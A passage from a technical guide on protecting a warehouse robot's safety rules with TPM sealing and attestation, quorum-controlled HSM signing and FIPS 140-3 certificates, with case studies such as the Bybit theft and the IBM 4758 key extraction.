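These approvals do not expire. Last year's rules file still has a valid approval, so an administrator who restores all of last year's software would get the key. Adding the rules counter to the policy prevents this. Each version's approval then requires that version's PCR values and a counter no higher than its version number. The gateway can start with version 42 of the rules while the counter is still at 41, but once the counter rises to 42, the approval for version 41 no longer works. The team should specify an unsigned comparison, because according to the Trusted Computing Group the published sample code mishandled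 comparisons between two negative numbers.

Once the TPM releases the key, the key is in the gateway's memory. The enforcement program should then immediately extend the PCR with one more digest, so that no program can unseal the key again before the next restart. An attacker who can read the enforcement program's memory can still get the key, and a later section on compromised hosts covers this case. The safety team also needs its own copy of the key, because the sealed keys are lost if the TPM fails.

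### Reporting to a server

Sealing works without a network. A signed report, called a quote, also tells someone outside the warehouse what the gateway loaded. The company's server, the verifier, uses it as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and names the PCRs it wants.
2. The TPM signs the nonce together with a hash of those PCR values. It uses an attestation key, which never leaves the TPM.
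3. The gateway returns the quote and its event log, a list of every measurement in order.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. An old quote fails because it contains an old nonce.
5. The verifier recomputes the PCR values from the log and compares them with the quote.
6. The verifier looks up each digest in the log in its list of expected values.

The log needs no separate protection. Suppose an administrator has changed the rules file, so its digest is 31 instead of 30.

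| Rules file that the gateway loaded | Digest in the log | Result computed from the log | Value in the quote | Verifier's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30 | 31 | 31 | Accept |
| Altered, honest log | 31 | 32 | 32 | Reject, because the digest is not on the list |
| Altered, forged log | 30 | 31 | 32 | Reject, because the log and the quote disagree |

The safety team can generate the list of expected values when it builds and signs each release. It also has to remove old entries, or a gateway with last year's rules will still pass the check. Firmware from outside suppliers is harder to handle, because an update can change a digest before the team knows about the update.

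The verifier also has to know which gateway's TPM produced the quote. Each TPM has an endorsement key, usually with a certificate from its manufacturer. A certificate authority certifies the attestation key after checking that it is in the same TPM as the endorsement key. This shows that a genuine TPM signed the quote, but an altered gateway could pass the nonce to an unaltered one and return that gateway's quote. For this problem, the Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) refers readers to platform certificates, which tie a particular TPM to a particular device. For a small fleet, the company can instead record each gateway's endorsement key before installation.

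A TPM quote covers only what the gateway loaded, so it doesn't show whether an attacker has since taken over a program. The verifier can withhold jobs, and it can also withhold a short-lived permit that the microcontroller requires.

### Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

| | Discrete TPM | Firmware TPM | Virtual TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | A separate chip on the circuit board | A protected part of the main processor | A program on the server that hosts a virtual machine |
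| Where it keeps its data | Inside the chip | Usually encrypted, in a flash chip on the circuit board | In storage that the host controls |
| Whom the company has to trust | The TPM's maker | The processor's maker | Whoever runs the host |
| Main physical or administrative weakness | Exposed wires to the processor | Faults in the processor, and old copies of the flash chip's contents | The host's administrator can copy or restore the data |
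| Use for the robot | Gateways on the warehouse floor | Gateways whose flash chip has sound protection against rollback | Test gateways in a simulation |

Some processors also contain an integrated TPM, a separate circuit in the same package. It has no exposed wires connecting it to the processor, and it does not share the main processor's firmware.

A robot that will run until 2041 also needs a TPM whose signatures can withstand quantum computers. Version 185 of the specification added ML-DSA for attestation keys and ML-KEM (a method for exchanging secrets) for endorsement keys, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026). Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026) reports that the group now calls a TPM "PQC-ready" if it implements version 1.07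 of the PC profile, and "PQC-upgradable" if an update could make it do so. The group had not yet started certifying such TPMs, so for now the company has to ask the vendor for evidence.

### Interception between the TPM and the processor

When a discrete TPM releases the actuator key, the key travels over wires on the circuit board, and anyone who taps them can read it unless the software has requested encryption. The guarantee that only approved software receives the key then fails, even though the TPM checked the PCR values correctly. ITPro's *It's not a good look for the PC ecosystem as a whole* reports that an attacker with a cheap tool can do this on a laptop in less than a minute.

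The best countermeasure for the robot is an encrypted session, which TPM 2.0 supports. The start-up program needs to know the TPM's public key in advance, because a device on the wires could otherwise substitute its own key. Laptop owners can also set a PIN, but nobody is there to type one when a robot restarts at night. Switches that detect an open cover help less than they used to. Ian Pratt of HP told ITPro that a training session at the Black Hat security conference had taught people how to defeat them. HP has announced its own protection, TPM Guard, as a firmware update and hopes to make it an industry standard.

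An attacker who can alter the traffic may also send the TPM false measurements, so that the PCRs record software that never ran. Encrypting the released key doesn't prevent this. If the company leases robots to customers who have a motive to try this attack, a TPM inside the processor package is the safer choice.

### Attacks on firmware TPMs

In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) attacked the firmware TPM in AMD processors. With a few hours of physical access, they disturbed the processor's supply voltage and extracted the secret that protects the TPM's stored data. They could then decrypt all of that data without sending the TPM any commands. This bypassed PCR conditions and limits on PIN guesses, which restrict only the TPM's own commands.

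Disk encryption can mix a long passphrase into the key, so an attacker who has the TPM's data must still guess the passphrase. The unattended robot can't use this defence because nobody is there to enter one. A discrete TPM avoids this particular attack, and giving each robot its own key again limits the loss if one key is stolen.

In November 2026, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin published an attack called Hello Again, which undermines the guarantee that a TPM's stored data cannot return to an earlier state. Firmware TPMs keep the count of failed PIN attempts in a flash chip outside the processor. A TPM normally allows 32 attempts and then one every ten minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs*. At that rate, trying all one million six-digit PINs takes about 19 years. The researchers estimated that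 an attacker who controls the count could try them all in 20 days against BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption.

The guarantee failed for several reasons. Some AMD machines had flash chips with no protection against rollback. On others, the AMD firmware did not check that the flash chip had raised its counter, according to unwire.hk's *BitLocker PIN 防護被破 6 位數暴力破解時間 由 19 年縮至 20 天* (2026). Some Winbond chips exposed the key that authenticates their counter messages. Intel replied that the researchers had shown no flaw in its own components and had not reproduced the attack on Intel machines without the faulty flash chips.

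The researchers tested PINs, but the robot's rules counter would be part of the same stored data. A customer who could return the counter from 42 to 41 would make the approval for version 41 valid again. AMD scheduled firmware fixes for November 2026 to February 2027, which computer makers then have to distribute. Tom's Hardware reports no remedy for the Winbond flaw except a different flash chip. A TPM can sign the contents of an index, so the verifying server can also record the highest counter value it has seen from each gateway and withhold jobs if a later report is lower.

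### Flaws in the shared reference code

Many vendors build their TPMs from reference code published by the Trusted Computing Group, so one mistake in it can appear in many products. In June 2025, CIRCL's *CVE-2025-2884* (2025) recorded a flaw in the reference code's function for computing authentication codes. The function did not check that the requested signature scheme suited the key, so it could read memory beyond the intended data. This can expose secrets inside the TPM or crash it. Debian's *CVE-2025-2884* lists a separate number for the same flaw in libtpms, a library for virtual TPMs. A firmware or software update fixes the flaw by adding the missing check.

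A more serious flaw for the robot became public on 11 August 2026. Two Intel researchers found that the reference code did not fully erase a key's data before reusing the memory, so a TPM could certify that it held a key that was actually outside it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) warns that an attacker could obtain a certificate for a false attestation key and then forge quotes with any PCR values. The verifier would see the approved value of 31 regardless of what the gateway had loaded. The attack requires elevated privileges on the machine, which the robot's administrator has.

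The flaw affected every version of the code up to 184. On 12 August, the CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) listed AMD and Intel as affected and four other vendors as unaffected. The status of the remaining 31 vendors, including the makers of common discrete TPMs, was unknown.

The company doesn't have to wait for every TPM to be updated. When a TPM certifies a key, it reports the key's name and a qualified name, which also depends on where the key belongs inside the TPM. The two are identical for a key from outside, so the certificate authority can reject any key whose names match. This check works even on a TPM that still has the flaw, provided the authority also switches to the newer certification procedure in the Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026).

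The guidance also covers a timing flaw from the same day. An attacker who measures how long a TPM takes to decrypt messages with an RSA key could recover the secret that the certificate authority sends to the endorsement key, and again forge attestations. Elliptic-curve endorsement keys are not affected. A company that must keep RSA can set a deadline, because the attacker needs about one decryption for each bit. If the fastest TPM takes 100 milliseconds per decryption, a limit of 100 seconds allows 1,000 decryptions, too few to recover half of a 2,048-bit message.

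Some TPMs accept older firmware after an update, so rollback is a risk here too. The gateway's own software often installs the update and reports the result, and an administrator can falsify that report. Since version 184, TPMs can support keys tied to one firmware version, so that the TPM itself proves which version it runs. If administrators aren't sure that all their TPMs block rollback, the Trusted Computing Group advises them to keep checking for the flaws rather than trust a TPM indefinitely after one successful update.

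## Signing and changing rules with a hardware security module

The robot's gateway accepts any rules file signed with the rules key if its version is recent enough. Anyone who can use that key can therefore change the rules on every robot without attacking any of them. A hardware security module (HSM) prevents people from copying the key, but the safety team also needs a procedure to control what is signed with it.

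### Inside an HSM

An HSM is usually a server card or a rack-mounted box with its own processor, memory and source of random numbers. Other computers can interact with it only by sending commands, such as "create a key" or "sign this hash". Chabaud notes that HSMs show evidence of tampering through labels and screws on the case and through logs and alarms in the software.

The safety team creates its keys inside the HSM and marks them non-exportable. If an engineer generated a key on a laptop and imported it, nobody could be sure that no copy remained on the laptop. Non-exportable usually means that the key never leaves the HSM in readable form, though an encrypted copy may still leave as a backup.

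Each person who uses the HSM has a role. A security officer creates accounts and sets policies but cannot sign, custodians approve signatures, and an auditor can only read the log. If one administrator had all these powers, they could reduce the quorum to one, sign a file and change the quorum back.

Each of the five custodians has a smart card or USB token. Some HSMs count separate approvals. Others divide a secret into shares and unlock their keys only when enough custodians present their shares. The usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, works as follows with small numbers. Suppose the secret is 42. The HSM picks two random numbers, 5 and 7, and gives custodian x the share

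f(x) = (42 + 5x + 7x²) mod 97

The five shares are 54, 80, 23, 77 and 48. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret by computing 3 × 54 − 3 × 80 + 23 = −55, which equals 42 mod 97. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two custodians together learn nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret from 0 to 96, exactly one formula of this kind fits their two shares.

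Before buying an HSM, the team should check when the device requires the quorum. Some models require it only to unlock a key, and then sign whatever the connected computer sends until someone locks the key again. The rules key needs three approvals for every signature, and each approval should include the hash of the file being signed.

The audit log records every command. If each entry contains a hash of the previous one, nobody can alter or remove an old entry without breaking the chain. Deleting the latest entries would still leave a valid chain, so the team should regularly copy the log to a computer that the HSM's administrators don't control. The log normally holds only the hash of a signed file, so the team has to keep the files as well.

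The team needs a second HSM in another building as a backup. The first HSM encrypts its keys with a backup key that only the two modules share. The second must require the same quorum, or a thief would use that one instead. This kind of backup does not suit LMS, because LMS uses one-time keys.

### How an HSM differs from a TPM

The speeds and prices in this table are rough.

| | TPM in a gateway | The safety team's HSM |
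|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Whoever administers the gateway, within limits that the firmware sets | The safety team, away from the robots |
| What authorises a signature | Software on the gateway, subject to any policy on the key | A quorum of custodians |
| Speed | A few to a few dozen signatures a second | About ten a second for a small USB model, thousands for a rack-mounted one |
| Price | A few dollars | Several hundred dollars for a USB model, often tens of thousands for a rack-mounted one |
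| Number needed | One per gateway | Two, including the backup |

Medam and Bruce say carmakers rarely use TPMs for tasks with strict deadlines, partly because TPMs respond relatively slowly. Speed hardly matters to a safety team that signs one rules file a week. The team should choose its HSM for its quorum and logging functions, which some cheap models lack.

### Changing a rule, step by step

Suppose builders have moved a wall in the warehouse, so the boundary of the loading bay has to move two metres. Version 42 of the rules file is in force, and the safety team wants to issue version 43.

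| Step | What happens | Error it prevents | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | An engineer edits a copy of the signed version 42 and numbers it 43 | Including an old or unapproved edit from someone's own copy | The changes, the reason and the engineer's name |
| Review | A second engineer tries the draft on a test gateway | A valid rule with an unwanted effect, such as a boundary that cuts across an aisle | Test results and the reviewer's name |
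| Offline display | A computer that has never had a network connection shows the whole text, the changes since version 42 and the hash | Approving a file that differs from the one on the screen | A printout that each custodian signs |
| Approval | Three of the five custodians compare the hash on the HSM's own screen with the printout, then approve it with their tokens | One person acting alone, or a swapped file | The hash, the time and the three names in the HSM's log |
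| Signature | The HSM signs, and the offline computer checks the signature against the file it displayed | A signature on something else | The signature and a log entry |
| Version increment | The team marks number 43 as used | Two different signed files with the same number, which a rollback counter cannot tell apart | An entry in the version register |
| Distribution | A server sends the file to three gateways, and to the rest a day later | A mistake that stops the whole fleet at once | A list of gateways and the versions they received |
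| Verification at the gateway | The enforcement program checks the signature and version, and the TPM reports what the gateway loaded | A damaged, altered or outdated file | A signed TPM report for each gateway |

The custodians need to see both the text, to know what the rules are, and the hash, to check that the file in the HSM matches the one on the offline computer. They should compare all 64 hexadecimal digits, because an attacker who needs to match only the first eight has to try about four billion variants of a file, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

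The HSM also has to sign the approval that lets each gateway's TPM release the actuator key under the new rules. This approval covers a hash of expected measurements, and no custodian can tell whether the hash is right by reading it. The offline computer should therefore calculate this hash from the approved rules file and software and print it beside the first one.

### The arithmetic of three out of five

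Suppose each custodian has a 0.05 chance of being compromised in a given year, through bribery, threats or a stolen token and PIN, and that the five cases are independent. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five and five ways to choose four. The probability that at least three are compromised is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

or about 0.12%. Tokens also get lost, and custodians leave or fall ill. If the team loses each share with probability 0.1, the same formula gives a probability of about 0.86% that three or more are missing and nobody can sign. Changing the size of the quorum reduces one risk and increases the other.

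| Approvals required | Probability that attackers have enough | Probability that the team has too few |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The team can reduce the risk of loss, without making an attack easier, by checking all five tokens every three months and replacing any that are missing. This lowers the chance of having too few from 0.86% to less than 0.07% a year. The team can also replace the rules key, but not the key whose hash is in the fuses.

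The independence assumption is the weak part of the calculation. Suppose all five custodians rely on the same software to show them what they are approving, and an attacker has a 1% chance of taking it over. The probability of a fraudulent approval then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Requiring all five approvals would lower it only to 1.0%, because the compromised software would deceive all five custodians.

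### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although its approvers kept their keys in hardware. The money was in a wallet controlled by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which carried out any request with enough valid signatures. According to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), three of the six signers signed the request used in the theft. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that Bybit used a Ledger device, a hardware wallet that stores keys.

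The signers prepared and approved transfers through a web application from another company, Safe{Wallet}. An October 2025 report by the MSMT, a group of eleven governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea, describes how the attack unfolded. Early in February the attackers tricked one of Safe{Wallet}'s developers into running malicious code. They used the developer's computer to get into the company's cloud account, and then altered the web application. Bybit's signers saw a routine internal transfer, but the request they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet. The attackers emptied it within 13 blocks, or less than three minutes.

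The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within days (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). According to the MSMT, the thieves had converted all the money to ordinary currency by September 2025. Bybit (2026) announced a lawsuit against North Korea and a court order freezing stolen assets.

The security company Sygnia traced the Bybit theft to Safe{Wallet}'s systems and, as of its interim report, had found no intrusion into Bybit's, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published four days after the theft, assumed instead that the attackers had compromised the signers' own devices. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, add that the altered application worked normally except when Bybit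 was about to move money from this wallet, so ordinary testing by other customers would not have revealed the change.

Each signature was valid and came from an authorised person. But all three people relied on the same web page, so the attackers had to compromise one supplier instead of three signers. Adding signers from another organisation does not necessarily help. The Indian exchange WazirX lost about $230 million in July 2024 from a wallet that required three signatures from its own staff and one from its custody provider, Liminal. The MSMT reports that investigators found no evidence of compromise on the three staff devices. It is still unclear how the attackers altered the request.

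Experts disagree about how much to blame Bybit's signers. Andrew Fierman of the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM that the signers approved the request without checking its full details on the hardware device. Rivas and colleagues also say that the signers trusted the web application, but they show that the true request would have been hard to recognise. A suitable device would have displayed long strings of digits and a field that had changed from 0 to 1, and Bybit had approved a legitimate request with the same unusual value in January. The explanation from Rivas and colleagues is more useful for designing a procedure, because people who approve unreadable data every week will eventually approve a request they should have rejected.

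The same trick would work on the safety team if its screen showed the boundary moving by two metres while the HSM received a file that shrank the loading bay to a single point. The file would still contain the rule against reversing in the bay, but the rule would never apply. The offline computer should therefore draw the zones on a map as well as print their coordinates.

Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can perform only the kinds of transfer Bybit needed and describe each one in readable form. The robot's equivalent is a rules file with a short list of permitted fields, none of which refers to another file or changes the meaning of other fields. Rivas and colleagues also recommend an internal service that checks requests against a fixed policy.

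Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* proposes simulating a request before signing it, comparing the raw data with the display, and delaying large withdrawals. A delay is useful for the robot too, but it should come before signing, because anyone can install a signed rules file on a gateway they control, just as Bybit's attackers submitted the signed request themselves. If the team signs version 43 and then discovers that it is bad, the team has to issue version 44 and raise the rollback counter on every gateway.

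### Permitted commands, forbidden result

An attacker who can't deceive the custodians might look for a weakness in the HSM's commands. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, two doctoral students at Cambridge, extracted keys from the IBM 4758, a security module that banks used to protect cash machine keys. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes the module as a card that fitted inside a PC, cost about $4,000 and had state-of-the-art tamper resistance.

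The attack used the card's ordinary commands, without tampering with the case. Many of these cards ran an IBM program called the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA). Universitat Politècnica de València's *IBM CCA API* explains that the card kept one master key inside and used it to encrypt all the other keys, which were stored on the host computer. Programs on the host sent the card an encrypted key with a command to use it.

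The CCA was supposed to require two or more people to combine their permissions before any sensitive operation, but the attack succeeded with one person's very limited permissions. The attack broke none of the rules for individual commands, and no rule covered what someone could learn by combining the results of several.

Bond, in *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets*, identifies two general causes of such attacks. First, the modules let users create keys with known mathematical relationships to each other, so someone could use one key to misuse data protected by another. Second, they let users create very large numbers of keys of the same type. An attacker who needs any one of a thousand keys has to make only about a thousandth as many guesses as one who needs a particular key.

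Clayton and Bond, in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, report that an earlier theoretical attack had overlooked how banks really worked. Their practical version collected all the data it needed in a single ten-minute session. They did the rest of the work away from the bank, but had to finish within a few days because the bank's monitoring might discover the intrusion. Later versions of the CCA changed the commands to prevent Bond's attack.

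The safety team's HSM could have a similar flaw. Suppose one command exports a signing key encrypted with the backup key, and another decrypts messages with any key the user names. Both commands have legitimate uses, but a user could export the signing key with the first and decrypt it with the second. To prevent this, the team should give each key a single purpose that nobody can change, so that the backup key can encrypt other keys but never decrypt messages. The team should also disable every command except those needed to create a key, sign with a quorum, make and restore a backup, and read the log.

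An audit that tests each command separately will miss this kind of flaw. According to Finextra's *Students crack bank security systems*, a US government agency had validated the physical security of such devices but not their software. A buyer therefore has to check which parts of an HSM its certificate covers.

### Running the owner's checks inside the HSM

An ordinary HSM signs a hash and can't check the contents of the file it came from, so it will sign a dangerous rules file if three custodians approve it. Several manufacturers sell HSMs that can run a program written by the owner. The safety team could use one to run some of its own checks on the device that holds the key.

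The program would receive the entire 4 KB rules file instead of its hash. It would sign only if all of these conditions held:

- The top speed is no more than 1.5 m/s.
- The version number is exactly one higher than that of the last file it signed.
- The loading bay has at least its minimum area, and the rule against reversing there is present.
- Three custodians have approved the hash of this exact file.

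The first three conditions hold even if an attacker has deceived or bribed all five custodians. They form the fixed policy check that Rivas and colleagues recommended to Bybit, placed where a compromised web application or office computer cannot alter it. The check cannot verify that the new boundary matches the real wall, so the custodians are still necessary.

The program adds code that everyone has to trust. Besides the HSM maker's firmware, the team now relies on its own checks, the code that reads the rules file, the tools that built the program, and whatever separates the program from the keys. Medam and Bruce warn that making car HSMs programmable enlarges the attack surface and makes formal verification and certification harder. An error in reading a malformed file could expose the key if the program can reach the memory where the key is stored.

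An HSM's security depends heavily on its software. Among IBM 4758 cards, only those running the CCA were vulnerable to the Cambridge attack. Chabaud also mentions a case in which HSMs turned out to need protection against tampering with their application firmware as well as their cryptographic processors.

The HSM's program and the gateway's program might also read the same file differently. Suppose a file lists the top speed twice, first as 1.5 m/s and then as 3.0 m/s. If the HSM's program uses the first value and the gateway's program uses the second, the HSM will approve 1.5 m/s but the gateway will apply 3.0 m/s. Both programs should reject any file with a repeated or unknown field, and the team should test them on the same set of faulty files. The microcontroller on the motor cable would still enforce 1.5 m/s in this example, but it provides no such backup for the loading bay.

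Anyone who can replace the program can also remove its checks, so installing a new version should require at least as many custodians as signing new rules, and preferably four of the five. The team can accept the higher risk that too few custodians will be available because it will rarely need to update the program. If the key's policy allows only this program to use the key, nobody can bypass the checks by sending the HSM an ordinary signing command.

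For the warehouse company, a few numerical checks in a program of several hundred lines are probably worth the extra code. A full simulation of the robot's movements is not, because nobody could analyse it completely. It can instead run on a separate computer during the review, where an error cannot expose the key.

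## Reading a FIPS 140-3 certificate

The safety team can't open an HSM and check its circuits and code before buying it, so it will probably rely on the module's FIPS 140-3 certificate. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, takes its security requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790:2012 and its test methods from a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759 (Federal Register, 2019). A certificate shows that particular versions of a module met those requirements when a laboratory tested them.

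### What the laboratory tests

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the validation programme together. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), the manufacturer has an independent accredited laboratory test the module, and the two agencies then review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate. For each requirement, ISO/IEC 24759 states what must be true of the module, what evidence the manufacturer must supply and what steps the tester must take. NIST modifies some of these in its SP 800-140 series, which also lists its approved algorithms.

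The manufacturer draws the module's boundary, which may enclose only part of the product on sale. Thales TCT, a US company that sells HSMs to the government, gives the example of a server in which only an internal card is the validated module. This matters for the signing procedure, in which the custodians compare a hash on the HSM's screen with a printout. If the boundary encloses only the card and the screen is on the outer box, no laboratory has tested whether the screen shows the hash that the card will sign.

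Cooper and Schaffer (2019), in *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, list eleven areas of requirements.

| Area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Module specification | The boundary, the approved algorithms and any excluded components |
| Interfaces | Every path by which data enters or leaves |
| Roles, services and authentication | Who may use which commands, and how they prove it |
| Software and firmware security | Whether the module detects changes to its own code |
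| Operating environment | The operating system beneath the module, if it has one |
| Physical security | Seals, enclosures and tamper sensors |
| Non-invasive security | Leaks through timing, power use or radio emissions |
| Management of sensitive security parameters | How keys and passwords are created, moved, stored and erased |
| Self-tests | Checks that the module runs on itself |
| Life-cycle assurance | Design, testing, delivery and instructions |
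| Mitigation of other attacks | Defences that the manufacturer claims against anything else |

The laboratory rates each applicable area from Level 1 to Level 4, and the module's overall level is the lowest of these ratings. NIST's list of validated modules includes several from Apple with "SL2/PHY3" in their names, meaning Level 2 overall with Level 3 physical security. A salesperson could truthfully say such a module has "Level 3 physical security", so the safety team should ask for the overall level.

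### The four levels

This table summarises the requirements of ISO/IEC 19790 for a hardware module.

| Level | Physical protection | Operator authentication | Abnormal voltage and temperature | Fault injection | Zeroization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | None | No requirement | No requirement | The operator may erase secrets by a written procedure |
| 2 | An opaque covering, with seals, coatings or locks that show tampering | By role | No requirement | No requirement | The module erases unprotected secrets itself and reports when it has finished |
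| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating; opening a cover or door triggers erasure | By individual identity | Either sensors that shut the module down or erase its secrets, or a test showing that extremes do not compromise it | No requirement | As at Level 2 |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction, even without external power, and triggers erasure | By identity, with more than one factor | Sensors are compulsory | The manufacturer must provide protection and document it | Immediate and uninterruptible; it also covers encrypted secrets |

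The important step for a quorum is from Level 2 to Level 3. A Level 2 HSM may authenticate only the custodian role, in which case one person with the shared password could approve the same file three times. A Level 3 HSM must identify the person acting, although no level requires a quorum.

FIPS 140-3 addresses fault injection only at Level 4. The attacks on the RP2350 microcontroller and AMD's firmware TPM injected faults by very briefly disturbing the supply voltage. Level 3 covers conditions outside the normal operating range, such as an overheated case or a supply voltage that has drifted too low, but a module can meet those requirements and still be vulnerable to a well-timed pulse. This gap may not matter much for an HSM in a locked office, but fault injection is one of the most likely attacks on a microcontroller in a robot leased to a customer who wants it to go faster.

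### Side-channel tests that nobody requires yet

A side-channel attack works out a key from measurements of a module's timing, power use or radio emissions. The timing flaw in TPMs that became public in August 2026 is an example. ISO/IEC 19790 calls for tests against such attacks at Levels 3 and 4, and many summaries of FIPS 140-3 describe these tests as routine at those levels. ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024) specifies how to measure the results.

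NIST's programme does not automatically use ISO's measurements. Schaffer's *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (2020), part of the SP 800-140 series, replaces the relevant annex of the ISO standard. NIST later published a draft revision for comment, but in May 2026 it still listed the March 2020 version as the only final one. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, which logs changes to the programme's detailed guidance, records no approval of test metrics up to September 2025.

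NIST therefore appears not to have approved any. For now, manufacturers following its guidance describe side-channel defences under "mitigation of other attacks", and certificates commonly mark non-invasive security as not applicable. A Level 3 certificate doesn't show that anyone has measured what an HSM leaks while it signs. If the team cares about this leakage, it should ask the manufacturer for a separate test report.

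### Level 4 is rare

NIST's basic list had 754 active certificates on 14 November 2026, but it doesn't show each module's standard or level, so a buyer has to open the individual certificates to find those at Level 4. IBM's 4758 was the first module to reach Level 4 under FIPS 140-1, and its 4769 reached that level under FIPS 140-2. According to NIST, the 4769's successor, the 4770, was still under review at the end of November 2026.

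The 4758's Level 4 certificate covered the hardware and the low-level software that started it, but not the CCA, the program that Bond and Clayton attacked. One of the modules now under review is named "IBM 4770-001 CCA Hardware Security Module", which suggests that its boundary includes the CCA.

Manufacturers sometimes mention Level 4 before they have a certificate. Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* announces a certificate for one HSM and describes another, the CSe-Series, as "designed to meet" Level 4 physical protection. That phrase states only what the designers intended. Physical protection is also just one area of the standard, so passing a Level 4 test there would not by itself make the module Level 4 overall.

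### A Level 3 certificate, line by line

Suppose the safety team is considering the Luna T7, an HSM from Thales TCT. Each certificate has a page on NIST's website that links to the module's security policy. In this public document, the manufacturer describes the module and the settings it needs.

| Line | Luna T7 | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Number and date | 5450, 29 July 2026 | The certificate says nothing about discoveries after that date |
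| Module name | Luna T7 | The name on the product's box may be different |
| Type | Hardware | The physical requirements apply |
| Overall level | 3 | Operators must identify themselves individually |
| End of active status | July 2031 for a full validation, July 2028 for an interim one | Either date is long before 2041, when the company plans to retire the robots |

ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation* reports that Thales builds the module into four products, including a server card, a network HSM and a cloud service. The certificate does not automatically extend to the rest of each product. The article also stresses that Thales makes the modules entirely in the US, which may matter to a government buyer but is not part of the test. NIST's *Validated Modules* notes that the standard sets no requirements for a module's supply chain or for the reliability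 and ownership of its supplier.

The next line to read is the firmware version. ExecutiveBiz reports that version 7.15.1, then scheduled for August, had passed NIST's tests for ML-DSA and LMS, two signature schemes that the safety team might use. These tests compare a program's output with known answers, and NIST warns that passing them is not enough for a product to meet the standard. To sign rules with ML-DSA on a certified module, the team has to find 7.15.1 among the certificate's firmware versions and ML-DSA among its approved algorithms.

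Few certificates would pass this check. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) counted 854 public validation records. Of these, 23 covered ML-DSA or ML-KEM, and only six of those 23 were for HSMs.

The certificate applies only while the module runs in its approved mode. Many HSMs offer algorithms that NIST has not approved, often for long-standing customers, and the laboratory does not test these. The security policy explains how to switch on the approved mode, usually during installation, and describes the indicator that shows whether an operation used an approved algorithm. The team should record that indicator with every signature, since an administrator might later change the mode.

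A caveat is a condition attached to the certificate. Some caveats only require the owner to follow the installation instructions or fit the supplied seals. Another reads "No assurance of the minimum strength of generated SSPs (e.g., keys)", where SSPs are sensitive security parameters. It applies when the laboratory could not confirm the quality of the random numbers used to generate the keys, for example because those numbers come from outside the module. The safety team should reject an HSM with this caveat, because the team plans to create its signing keys inside the HSM.

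Lastly, the team should read the list of excluded components. The standard lets a manufacturer exempt parts from the requirements if it can show that a fault in them would not harm security. Excluding a fan is reasonable, but excluding the reader for the custodians' tokens would be worrying. The certificate cannot cover the team's own program for checking rules files, because the team will write it after the laboratory has finished. The security policy should show whether loading that program takes the HSM out of its approved mode.

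### What no level covers

The standard requires the module to check who is calling, but not whether the caller is honest or has been deceived, so even a Level 4 module would not have protected Bybit's signers from a false web page.

The standard does not cover whether a signed rule is sensible. NIST's active list of validated modules includes Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI. The certificate concerns how the chip handles keys and encryption, and is no evidence that an AI model running on it behaves well.

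The gateway's behaviour is also outside the boundary, so a certificate for an HSM or a TPM does not show that the gateway follows the signed rules.

Finally, the certificate does not cover newer firmware. A manufacturer may fix a serious flaw within a week, but the repaired version has to go through the programme before it appears on a certificate. The management manual has a separate procedure for modules with published vulnerabilities, which should shorten the wait. Until then, an owner can run either the tested version or the repaired one. The warehouse company has no legal duty to use a validated version, so it should install the repair and record how the installed version differs from the validated one.

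### Two certified products that failed

In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune, who worked for the hardware wallet maker Ledger, presented *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* at the Black Hat conference. They had studied an HSM from a major manufacturer they did not name. An attacker who could send it commands over the network could take full control of it without logging in, then read out its keys and the administrators' credentials. The module's central guarantee, that keys never leave it without authorisation, failed because of programming errors in the code that handled commands.

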